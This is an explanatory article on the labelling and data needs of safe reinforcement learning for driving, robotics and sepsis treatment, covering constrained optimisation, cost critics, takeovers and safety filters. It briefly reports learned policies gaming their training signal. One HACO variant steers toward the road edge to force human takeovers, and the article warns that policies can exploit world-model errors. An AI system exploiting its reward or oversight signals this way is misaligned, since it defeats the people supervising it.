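# Data and labelling requirements for safe reinforcement learning in high-stakes domains

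## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what has to be labelled?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives scores for the results, and changes its behaviour to score higher over time. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the system to keep harm within a stated limit while doing its task well. Researchers study it for robots, self-driving cars and medical treatment, where a system that pursued only its score could injure someone. The standard methods use two numbers for every moment of experience, one measuring progress at the task and one measuring how unsafe the moment was. Instruments can usually supply the progress number, but the safety number often depends on human judgment, and people can rarely provide it moment by moment.

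### A car joining a highway

A car on a slip road has to merge into busy traffic. Several times a second, its control program receives a description called the *state*: the car's own speed and heading, and the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. The program then outputs an *action*, a setting of throttle and steering. The traffic moves on, and a new state results. The state, the action and the following state make up one *transition*. The *policy* is the rule that selects an action from what the program observes. It is now usually a neural network, which training adjusts. An *episode*, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete run from the slip road to the end of the drive or to a crash.

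Each transition has a *reward*, which measures progress at the task, and a *safety cost*, which measures how unsafe the step was. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses a highway simulator that keeps the two separate. The reward grows with forward speed and includes no penalty for a collision, although a collision ends the episode. A policy trained on reward alone therefore drives fast and close to other vehicles. The cost is 1 when the car comes within 0.2 simulator units of another vehicle, and 0 otherwise.

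In a simulator, one line of code can compute that cost because the program has the exact position of every vehicle. Such rules are hard to write for real roads. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. Most observers would accept this at low speed, but not at high speed on a clear road. A sensor can time how long the car spends outside its lane, but a fixed cost per second would not match these judgments.

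### A limit on the average

The standard formal model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which the literature credits to Eitan Altman's work of the late 1990s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the car got there. The model asks for the policy that solves

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]  subject to  E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and safety cost of each step, T is the number of steps, E is the average over the episodes the policy would produce, and d is the *budget*. Many papers also apply a discount, multiplying each successive term by another factor slightly below 1 so that later events count for less.

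The budget limits the average cost across episodes. It does not guarantee a cost of at most d in every episode, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If d is 1, a policy that drives 99 episodes without a fault and spends 100 steps of the next one dangerously close to other cars meets the limit exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which one action inflicts one unit of damage each time the system picks it, and the episode ends when the system picks the other action. The best policy under an average limit of c picks the damaging action with probability c/(1+c), which is five times in six for a limit of five. Under that policy, about one episode in six ends with no damage and about one in three ends with more than five units. A policy optimised for a limit that must hold in every episode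 incurs exactly five units each time.

A small budget limits the chance of a violation in a single episode. If costs are 0 or 1, the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to relate different forms of the problem. A policy that meets a budget of 0.01, without discounting, therefore has at most a 1% chance of a violation in any episode. A budget of 25 gives no such assurance, yet it is a common setting in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks on which much of the field tests its methods.

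A budget of zero requires violations to have probability zero, because safety costs are never negative and so can't cancel out in the average. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive budget suits wear and tear or battery use, where some cost is tolerable, but misstates the goal where any violation is a catastrophe. The benchmark *HASARD* (2025) applies both soft and hard rules to a game scene with lava. Under the soft rule the player may step on the lava and lose some health, while under the hard rule any contact ends the episode. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating collisions as hard violations and a slight, recoverable excess of speed as a soft one.

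Setting the violation limit to zero does not eliminate violations. Wagner and colleagues trained eleven methods, including their own, with a limit of zero. In a task where a simulated robot must reach targets among hazards, the safest method completed 88% of its episodes without a violation, but it earned negative reward and hardly did the task. Their own method earned positive reward and completed 68% of its episodes without a violation. When they relaxed the limit for the other methods from 0 to 15, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and gained little reward.

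Stricter formulations do not reduce the labelling either. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) aim for safety at all times instead of on average. They replace the safety cost with a safety margin, a graded number for every state that is negative once the system has failed. The margin requires more information per step than a label of 0 or 1. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) notes that such a graded function is often unavailable in practice.

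### A price that rises and falls

Most training algorithms are built to maximise one quantity, and the constrained problem has two. The Lagrangian method joins them by putting a price on safety cost. The price is a number λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, which is never below zero. Write J_r for a policy's expected total reward and J_c for its expected total cost. Rao and colleagues give the standard form:

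minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over policies of  J_r − λ(J_c − d)

For a given price, the policy maximises reward minus priced cost. The price moves in the opposite direction, towards whatever makes the expression smaller. If J_c exceeds d, a higher λ makes it smaller, so λ goes up. If J_c is below d, a lower λ does, so λ goes down. In practice the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the price. Gelo and colleagues use the common rule

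λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

where C is the average cost in the latest batch of data and α is a small step size.

Suppose that the highway car may spend two steps per episode too close to other vehicles, so d = 2, and let α = 0.1 and λ start at zero. Training might run like this:

| Round | Average cost C | C − d | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +10 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8 | +6 | +0.6 | 1.6 |
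| 3 | 3 | +1 | +0.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |

If a step at full speed earns a reward of 1, an unsafe step at full speed is worth 1 at the start, 0 after the first round and −0.6 after the second, so training favours leaving more room. Once the car is safer than the budget requires, the penalty for unsafe steps falls and speed counts for somewhat more again.

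The multiplier λ responds late because it is a running sum of past excesses. In the table, λ peaks just as the cost comes back to the budget, and by then the policy is becoming too cautious. λ then falls for too long and the violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as the behaviour of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error. They damped the swings by making λ respond also to the present excess and its rate of change. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the instability as broadly recognised, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller that contains the earlier update rules as special cases. The update rule has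 a different problem when the budget is zero. C − d can then never be negative, so, as Wagner and colleagues point out, λ can only rise, and the result depends heavily on its starting value.

### The cost critic

Choosing actions well requires considering later costs as well as immediate ones. Steering into a narrow gap may have zero cost at that step but lead to a near-collision three seconds later. Training therefore uses a *cost critic*, usually a second neural network, which estimates the total safety cost of taking a given action in a given state and following the car's policy from then on. A reward critic estimates total reward in the same way.

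The critic learns from one transition at a time. Call its estimate Q_c(s, a), for state s and action a. The training procedure takes a recorded transition with safety cost c and next state s′, and computes a target:

target = c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy would choose next and γ is the discount. It then nudges Q_c(s, a) towards the target. If a violation happens at step 150, the estimate for step 150 goes up. On later passes the estimate for step 149 rises because its target includes the estimate for step 150, then the one for step 148, and so on back to the decision that led the car into the gap.

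Each of these targets includes c, the cost of a single transition. Without c, the critic has no target to update its estimate towards, so the method normally needs a cost for every transition. A total for the whole episode is not enough, because at step 120, for example, the critic has to predict the cost from that step onwards, and the share that came earlier cannot be worked out from the total. Low and colleagues describe known step costs and a known limit as the typical assumptions of safe reinforcement learning. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, describe a cost function evaluated on every transition as a requirement of existing methods that learn from recorded data.

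Even when every step has a cost label, the critic may still have too little to learn from. If the only non-zero cost in a 200-step episode falls on the last step, the other 199 transitions are labelled zero, and the cost signal must propagate back through many steps to reach the early ones. Gelo and colleagues took a critic trained on such costs and mapped its predictions across the highway. It predicted nearly all the cost at the final unsafe configuration and close to zero elsewhere, even where the car was already dangerously near other vehicles. In theory the best policy under these sparse costs is the right one, but it is hard to estimate from limited data.

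### Learning from records

In *online* learning the policy acts during training, and each round of driving supplies new transitions. If the critic wrongly rates a manoeuvre as safe, the car tries it and the cost appears in the next batch. Training can partly correct such mistakes this way, but only after the car has performed the unsafe manoeuvre. Vignola and colleagues observe that many algorithms for constrained problems ensure safety only once training has converged and may break the limit before then. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a public road or a hospital ward.

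*Offline* learning avoids the danger by using only a fixed set of recorded episodes. The records come from an earlier driver, human or machine, which the literature calls the behaviour policy. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), each record consists of a state, an action, the next state, a reward and a safety cost. The learner still maximises reward under a cost limit, but it must also keep the new policy within a set distance of the recorded behaviour.

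That additional constraint addresses a problem called *distribution shift*. Suppose that every recorded driver waited for the lorry to pass and merged behind it, but the new policy would accelerate and merge in front. No record contains that action, so the critics can only extrapolate, and their estimates may be badly wrong. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it searches for actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, and so tends to find actions for which the critics' predictions are too optimistic. In online training the next drive would expose the mistake, but in offline training nobody drives with the new policy until training is over.

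The severity of the shift depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the records include the situations and actions that the new policy will meet. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names distribution shift and limited coverage among the main obstacles to combining high reward with strict safety. Coverage of unsafe events is a particular problem because careful organisations record few accidents. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation* studies the extreme case, a dataset with no unsafe samples. Every safety cost in it is 0, so a critic can fit the data perfectly by predicting 0 everywhere, including for a crash. The method compensates by adding a plain-language description of the safety rule. Gelo and colleagues warn that the opposite imbalance is also harmful, because records dominated by unsafe episodes can make the learned policy too cautious,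 and too few safe examples can leave it without enough guidance about what to do instead.

Labels and coverage are separate needs. Even if a reviewer labelled every transition in the merging records correctly, the labels would provide no information about merging in front of the lorry, which the records don't include.

### Five kinds of label

A reviewer can judge recorded behaviour at several levels of detail:

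- A **step cost** attaches a number to every transition. Constrained methods expect this form, and it is expensive to produce by hand.
- A **segment label** gives one judgment for a stretch of consecutive transitions, such as two seconds of driving.
- A **stop label** marks the first unsafe step, where a supervisor halted the episode or would have halted it.
- An **episode label** gives one judgment for the whole run, usually safe or unsafe.
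- A **comparison label** picks the safer of two clips, without saying by how much.

One way to see how much detail disappears along this list is to count the answers that a reviewer could give. A label with N possible answers carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For an episode of 200 steps the figures are:

| Label | Possible answers | Maximum information |
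|---|---|---|
| Step costs of 0 or 1 | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |
| Segment labels, ten segments of 20 steps | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Stop label | 201 (any one step, or none) | about 7.7 bits |
| Episode label | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison label | 2 per pair of clips | 1 bit per pair |

Real labels carry less information than these maximums. Binary step labels would reach 200 bits only if each step were unsafe half the time and independently of its neighbours, but a car that is too close at one instant is usually still too close at the next. Labels also carry less information when violations are rare. If only one episode in twenty is unsafe, an episode label yields about 0.29 bits on average, because the reviewer nearly always answers "safe". At the same rate, a stop label yields about 0.67 bits if the violation is equally likely at any step. Graded step costs, however, can carry more than one bit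 each.

Measuring labels in bits also ignores what each answer is about. A comparison label ranks two clips by cost but doesn't give the cost of either. Adding the same amount to the cost of every step would not change any comparison between clips of equal length, so a learner that has only comparisons cannot tell whether either clip is within budget. Haroon and Fleming supplement their comparisons with 200 episode labels.

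Even "unsafe episode" has two meanings in the literature. Gelo and colleagues count an episode as unsafe if it contains any violation. Haroon and Fleming count it as unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget, so with a budget of 25, an episode with twenty unsafe steps counts as safe. Reviewers need to know which definition to apply, and adding up small violations against a budget is harder than spotting a single violation.

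Label names can also mislead. Gelo and colleagues call their supervision "trajectory-level" and binary, but their labelling function returns the position of the first unsafe transition, and they cut the record off there. By the count above, this is a stop label, which carries up to 7.7 bits rather than 1. Low and colleagues use "trajectory-level" for labels that accept or reject an episode, or its opening part up to some checkpoint. If a reviewer accepts the first 20 steps and rejects the first 40, the violation could be anywhere from step 21 to step 40.

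If a violation has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, a stop label determines the cost of every step up to the halt, which is 1 at the halt and 0 before it. The critic therefore has a cost c for each of its targets, even when warnings are rare. An episode label of "unsafe" doesn't determine any of the 200 step costs, so a method that starts from it must either infer those costs first or work without them.

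## Why is it hard to deploy in cars and robots?

Cars and robots log their own states and actions, so transitions are usually easy to collect, except for unsafe ones, which require somebody to let something unsafe happen. Safety labels take further work because somebody has to find the few bad seconds in hours of ordinary footage and decide how serious they were.

### Collisions as training data

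Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, counted the collisions that online training causes in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that places traffic, cones and warning triangles on generated roads. They trained SAC-Lagrangian, a standard constrained method, for a million steps. It caused about 1,840 collisions during training, and the finished policy still averaged 0.72 collisions per test episode. PPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes collisions similarly but uses a different learning algorithm, caused about 11,600.

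On a public road, any of those collisions could involve people who never agreed to take part. The Lagrange multiplier does little to prevent early collisions, because it rises only after the cost exceeds the budget.

### Ordinary driving contains few violations

Recordings of human drivers avoid this danger, but they contain very few violations. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) used cameras, radar and motion sensors to record 100 cars around Washington, DC, for about a year each. The 241 drivers received no special instructions. They covered about two million miles in 43,000 to 47,000 hours (the study gives two totals) and had 82 crashes, or about one every 25,000 miles. Of these, 49 were low-force contacts such as hitting a kerb or a small animal.

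A much larger successor, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), recorded about 3,400 drivers at six American sites between 2010 and 2013. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* puts the total at about 35 million miles and more than a million hours of video. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes in 5.5 million trip files, or about one event for every 1,300 files.

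The violations also cluster in a few drivers. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, analysed the 100-Car drivers and found that 7% of them had no crash, near-crash or lesser incident. The worst 7% each had at least three crashes or minor collisions within twelve months. A company that records only its best drivers therefore misses many of the unsafe examples.

Li and colleagues tested how well a policy can learn from competent driving alone. They recorded an hour of expert driving in MetaDrive, about 36,000 transitions, in which 98% of episodes reached the destination. A policy trained on this data by behaviour cloning reached the destination 1% of the time. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method that gives low value to actions missing from the data, reached it 11% of the time and averaged 6.82 collisions per episode. Part of the explanation is that an hour of driving is a small dataset.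 Another part is that the data contained few violations. The experts seldom got into trouble, so the data hardly covered how to get out of it.

### What simulators leave out

A simulator can produce and label as many collisions as a developer wants, but it also gives the policy cleaner information than a real vehicle gets. In MetaDrive, the policy receives 240 exact distance readings to nearby objects, and the car's speed, heading and distance from the road edge. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) say in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* that noisy camera images and complex human behaviour are hard to simulate. When they moved from simulated driving to physical robots, they also had to deal with delays in remote control.

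People behave differently in simulators too. Dingus and colleagues note that test subjects are often more alert and careful in a simulator than when driving alone in their own cars. Simulator sessions with human drivers may therefore miss the drowsiness and distraction that precede many real events.

Some developers replace the hand-built simulator with a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens after each action. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a policy may exploit the model's errors and appear to perform better than it does. The survey recommends using world models to screen candidate policies, predict risk and add training data, but not to replace measurements of physical outcomes.

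### How reviewers find an event

The naturalistic driving studies collected safety labels from real roads, but they recorded too much video for people to watch in full. The researchers used sensor rules, called *triggers*, to select moments for people to review. One trigger in the 100-Car study fired when a car braked or accelerated at 0.6 g or more, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. Another fired on braking between 0.4 and 0.5 g if the car was also within 100 feet of the vehicle ahead and would hit it within four seconds at the current closing speed. Drivers could also flag a moment by pressing a button on the dashboard.

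The team tuned the triggers after collecting about a tenth of the data. It wanted to miss fewer than 10% of real events while keeping false alarms below 30%. But ordinary motorists brake and steer much less uniformly than the lorry drivers in earlier studies, and no setting met both goals. The team chose to miss few events and accept many false alarms. Reviewers viewed over 110,000 candidate events and confirmed 10,548, so more than nine in ten were false alarms.

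For each candidate, a reviewer watched 90 seconds of video, from a minute before the trigger to 30 seconds after it. The team expected a reviewer to process about four events an hour. At that rate, the confirmed events alone would take some 2,600 hours. The reviewers sorted them into four levels:

| Level | Meaning | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Contact with any object, at any speed | 69 with complete data |
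| Near-crash | Somebody needed a rapid evasive manoeuvre | 761 |
| Incident | A milder evasive response, or a very close pass with no response | 8,295 |
| Non-conflict event | Added risk without a conflict, such as tailgating | 1,423 |

To turn these labels into safety costs, a developer would have to decide which levels count as violations. The whole study contains 69 violations if only crashes have a cost of 1, and 10,548 if all four levels do, though most of those are mild. The reviewers agreed with an expert on whether events were valid 88.4% of the time on average. Their kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65.

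SHRP 2 used stricter review. Its definition of a near-crash excludes premeditated manoeuvres, and an accelerometer cannot distinguish a planned swerve from an emergency one, so a reviewer has to judge what the driver intended. The work needed more than 100 trained reviewers. New reviewers could work at most four hours a day, and everyone took a ten-minute break each hour. Reviewers had to score 90% on a test before labelling new events, and a second person checked every crash and near-crash.

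The reviewers coded 75 variables for each event, including the times of its start, the driver's reaction, the impact or closest approach, and its end. Labelling the segment between those times is more useful for learning than giving the whole trip a single label. The team also coded more than 32,000 clips of normal driving for comparison.

Even this effort did not find every event. A later account, *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods*, reports more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes. Recording had ended in 2013, so the additional events must have come from further searching or from reviewers classifying events differently. Driving that no trigger selected is therefore unlabelled, and a developer who gives it a safety cost of zero will sometimes be wrong.

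### Takeovers as labels

Companies that test self-driving cars often put a *safety driver* behind the wheel to take control when the system is about to do something unacceptable. Each takeover provides both a stop label and a demonstration of what the policy should have done.

A driver's takeover is an imperfect label for unsafe behaviour. The driver may react late, so the step labelled unsafe comes after the actual mistake. Drivers also take over as a precaution, and then nobody can know whether a collision would have followed. Or they may take over because the car is stuck, which is a task failure but not a danger.

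Li and colleagues' human-AI copilot optimisation (HACO) was an early attempt to make takeovers the main training signal. A person at a steering wheel watches the policy drive in the MetaDrive simulator and presses a paddle to take over the driving. The system records both the policy's proposed action and the person's action. It uses no reward, and no safety cost from the simulator.

HACO trains two critics on these records. The first, called the proxy value function, gives the person's action a higher value than the action it replaced. It then spreads these values backwards through the transitions, as the cost critic does with safety costs. The second estimates future *intervention cost*. It learns in the same way as the cost critic, but its costs come from takeovers.

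The intervention cost is zero except at the first step of a takeover. At that step, it is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the policy's action and the person's, with each action treated as a vector. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers for steering and throttle. If the policy chose (−1, 0.5), a hard turn to one side, and the person chose (1, 0.5), the cosine is −0.6 and the cost is 1.6. If the policy chose (0.2, 0.5) and the person chose (0.1, 0.5), the cost is about 0.02. The low cost for similar actions limits the damage when a late takeover interrupts an action that was already correct. The policy maximises the proxy value minus the expected intervention cost, with a bonus for varied actions so that it explores what the person permits.

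Li and colleagues compared the results with other methods on roads that none of the learners had seen:

| Method | Training data | Collisions in training | Collisions per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | none | none | 0.16 | 98% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 steps | 1,840 | 0.72 | 73% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 36,000 recorded steps | none | 6.82 | 11% |
| HACO | 30,000 steps | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |

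HACO training took about 50 minutes, and the person was in control for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. The safety gain was almost entirely in fewer collisions during training, since the finished policy collided about as often as the SAC-Lagrangian one and about five times as often as the human driver. Training still produced thirty collisions, or one every 100 seconds, even with a person supervising. That is a large improvement in a simulator, but no road authority could accept that collision rate. The evidence is also thin, because the team repeated the main experiment only three times, with one person supervising each run.

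Two variants of HACO show how a learner can misuse takeovers. Without the intervention cost, the policy drove straight towards the edge of the road, because this forced a takeover and the proxy value function rated the resulting human actions highly. With a fixed cost of 1 for each takeover, the policy learned not to move in testing. Neither variant completed a test episode. Even the full method drove slowly and often gave way, which Li and colleagues attribute to supervisors slowing the car down to rescue it.

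HACO sets no limit on human intervention. It weighs a penalty for intervention against proxy value at a fixed rate, so training can settle on a policy that still needs a human to intervene if its proxy value is high enough.

### From the simulator to a corridor

The same research group later applied the idea to physical robots. PVP4Real, by Peng and colleagues, trains a critic to give +1 to the human action at a takeover and −1 to the action the person overrode. It spreads those values to the other transitions and adds behaviour cloning on the human actions. It again uses no reward or safety cost.

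A four-wheeled delivery robot trained in a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using only colour and depth images. Each training run had 2,000 steps at five per second, or about seven minutes of supervision. The robot then attempted each of four skills 20 times. It succeeded in every trial of driving straight and of stopping when a person suddenly stepped in front of it, in 85% of trials of avoiding static obstacles, and in 90% of trials of avoiding a moving person. Behaviour cloning with a similar amount of human demonstration succeeded in 25%, 60%, 50% and 45% of trials respectively.

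These are good results for seven minutes of a person's time, but the robot still failed one trial in ten when a person was walking around it. The published rates also don't separate getting stuck from hitting somebody.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) and, for autonomous driving, *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) continue the work on takeovers. Takeover data can also be used to train a model to predict when a person would intervene, instead of to copy the driver. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) train a group of models to imitate a person's decisions to block an action. Before each action, their system simulates the steps that would follow. If the simulated episode ends in a catastrophe, the system blocks the action and plans a safer one. This explicit safety rule stays in force after the person has left, whereas HACO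 and PVP4Real leave only a policy that has learned to avoid takeovers.

### Resets, operators and unfelt contact

A robot arm in a workshop endangers fewer people than a car, but it can still break what it is handling or damage itself. After each attempt, a physical robot also has to wait for an operator to reset the scene, for example by unfolding the shirt or emptying the cup, whereas a simulator resets instantly.

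Sensors also miss much of what matters in handling objects. The two-armed robots in experiments by the company Physical Intelligence receive their joint and gripper positions and images from three cameras, none of which directly measures how hard a gripper is pressing. Excessive force shows up only if something visibly bends or spills. Writing a rule to detect a spill in camera images is difficult, so a person usually judges the outcome.

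*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called RECAP. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The model is first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by people. The robot then practises a task, and operators label each episode as a success or a failure. In some episodes, an operator takes over by remote control to correct mistakes.

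The method turns that one label per episode into a signal for each step. Every step has a reward of −1, a successful ending has 0, and a failed ending has a large penalty. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total from any point onwards. In a successful episode this is simply minus the number of steps remaining. RECAP then scores each action by its *advantage*, which compares the prediction 50 steps later with the prediction now:

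advantage = rewards over the 50 steps + value afterwards − value before

If the robot seemed to need 3,000 more steps and 50 steps later seems to need 2,900, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50. If it has dropped a sleeve and now seems to need 3,200, the advantage is −250. Training tags roughly the best 40% of practice actions and every human correction as positive, and teaches the policy to produce actions that match a given tag, positive or negative. In use, the robot always receives the positive tag.

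For its four main tasks, the company collected about 4,100 practice episodes:

| Task | Time limit | Autonomous episodes | Episodes with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | none |
| Varied laundry | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 |
| Box assembly | 600 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

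If every box attempt ran to the time limit, the two rounds would take 320 hours of robot time, not counting resets. RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour on varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Amin and colleagues also tested whether labels could remove one fault, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 episodes, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. In the main text, they credit this to learning from outcomes without any interventions, but in the appendix they list 658 correction episodes for the same test. It is unclear whether episode labels alone were enough.

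### A failed task and an unsafe one

RECAP's labels record whether the robot completed the task. In the espresso task, the robot gets the same penalty for spilling coffee, dropping the portafilter (the metal handle that holds the grounds), or finishing too late, at 201 seconds. In box assembly, most failures occurred because the robot ran out of time, so the label mainly measured slowness.

The opposite error, counting a dangerous episode as a success, is more serious. A robot that swings its arm past someone's face but serves the coffee on time has succeeded. RECAP would reinforce the movement if it saved time, because each step has a reward of −1 and nothing in the reward measures danger. RECAP also has no separate safety penalty and enforces no limit on unsafe behaviour.

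The two kinds of label can diverge widely in driving. Li and colleagues also trained HACO and an ordinary reward-driven learner in CARLA, another driving simulator, and tested both in an unfamiliar town. Each policy completed 35% of its episodes, so a reviewer who recorded only success would have rated them equal. But HACO averaged 11.84 safety violations, while the other learner averaged 80.84.

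Collecting safety labels alongside success labels doesn't have to take much more work. Physical Intelligence's raters already judge each evaluation episode on several quality measures, which the company combines into one success label. They could answer a separate question about harm on the same form. *Physical AI* recommends that evaluations report the number of safety incidents and how often people intervened, as well as the success rate. Amin and colleagues use success rate and successful completions per hour as their two measures.

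### Filters trained on labelled failures

A *safety filter* handles safety separately from the task. It monitors the policy that does the task and overrides any action that would lead to a failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this method to failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bag. Its training data include unsafe demonstrations.

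The filter first learns a world model, which compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers z and predicts how z will change after each action. It also learns a failure classifier ℓ(z) from labelled images. *AnySafe* (2025) defines the failure set as all states where ℓ(z) is zero or less. The filter then computes a safety value V for each state. In its basic form, the calculation is

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), the highest V(z′) that any action can reach )

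where z′ is the predicted next state. Suppose that the bag has tipped so far that its contents are sliding out. Nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ is still positive, but every available action leads to a spill, so V is already negative. A reviewer therefore needs to label only the visible spill, and the calculation identifies the earlier states from which the robot could no longer prevent it. When the task policy heads towards such a state, a second policy, trained to keep V high, takes over.

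This explicit constraint applies at every step instead of on average. It also needs more labels than RECAP does. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) labels every recorded step −1 or 1 for whether a hazard is visible. *AnySafe* reduces the need for new labels when the rules change. The user supplies an image of the situation to avoid, and the filter treats sufficiently similar states as failures. Someone still has to calibrate the similarity threshold.

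A filter also depends on its world model, which can only learn about failures that somebody recorded. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* describes a model whose training data contained no examples of the robot entering the failure region. Such a model can predict a harmless outcome for an action that would actually cause a failure, and the filter then allows the action. To prevent this, developers have to record the robot failing, or make the filter treat unfamiliar predictions as unsafe and accept that it will sometimes block harmless actions.

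## Why is it hard to deploy in clinical decisions?

Hospitals already have many records of bad outcomes, whereas robot developers sometimes have to stage failures to record them. Intensive care staff log vital signs, test results and doses throughout, including when patients deteriorate and die. But these records seldom show whether a different treatment would have changed the outcome. No hospital can let a learning system find out by trial and error, so the system has to learn offline, from existing records.

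### Sepsis as a learning problem

Sepsis is the standard research case. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Either treatment can save a life or do harm, so doctors have to adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes.

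Much of the research follows the AI Clinician, a system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt it from 20,090 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Each state consists of 47 variables, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and recent treatment, and the system sorts the states into 750 groups. Each action is one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose, with five levels of each. An episode has at most 20 four-hour steps, from 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after it. The final step has a reward of +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. All earlier steps have a reward of zero, and there is no safety cost.

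### Sicker patients receive more treatment

A doctor's choice of dose depends on how ill the patient is, and the learner's variables capture only part of what the doctor knows. Ji and colleagues describe a simple case in which doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively. The following invented figures show the effect:

| Patients | Aggressive treatment | Light treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 of 400 die (40%) | 50 of 100 die (50%) |
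| Mildly ill | 4 of 100 die (4%) | 20 of 400 die (5%) |
| All | 164 of 500 die (33%) | 70 of 500 die (14%) |

Aggressive treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. But if the state omits severity, the learner has only the data in the bottom row, where aggressive treatment appears to more than double the death rate. A larger database would not help, because the comparison would still ignore severity.

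Statisticians call this *confounding*. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that it biased their learned policies against aggressive treatment. Ji and colleagues point to earlier work in which a policy of giving no drugs scored well against current practice under the same evaluation methods that the researchers had used to justify their learned policies.

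### Unusual treatments and small samples

Doctors also leave many possible treatments untried. Ji and colleagues examined one patient state, with mostly near-normal measurements, that appeared 632 times in the training data. Doctors gave the most common treatment, a very small volume of fluid and no vasopressor, 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived. They gave the learned policy's choice, a much larger volume of fluid plus a vasopressor, only six times. All six patients survived, so the algorithm assigned the rare treatment a higher value.

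Six survivors are very weak evidence that the rare treatment is better. If it had the same 92% survival rate as the common one, there would be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived. The AI Clinician discards actions that appear fewer than five times in a state, so it narrowly keeps this one.

Ji and colleagues also found a policy that recommended heavy treatment based on few examples. They examined the 100 states in which doctors had least often chosen the policy's action. Doctors had chosen it 6.4 times per state on average, compared with 154.5 times for their most common action. That most common action included no vasopressor in 99 of the states, but the policy recommended one in 87. Small samples can therefore push a policy towards heavy doses, even though confounding makes heavy treatment look worse than it is. A developer can't correct for both by making the policy uniformly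 more or less aggressive.

### One outcome for twenty decisions

A death within 90 days gives the learner a single penalty for up to 20 decisions, each with 25 options. The cause may be one dose, several together, or none of them. In Ji and colleagues' study, one patient died of respiratory failure from lung disease, pneumonia and advanced lung cancer. His final reward was −100, and the learner had to attribute it to fluids and vasopressors because its model included no other actions.

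Survival cannot replace a safety label, just as a robot's success label cannot, because a patient can survive a dangerous overdose or die after faultless care. With enough patients, a critic can learn which treatments tend to precede death, but the confounding and small samples described above distort what it learns too.

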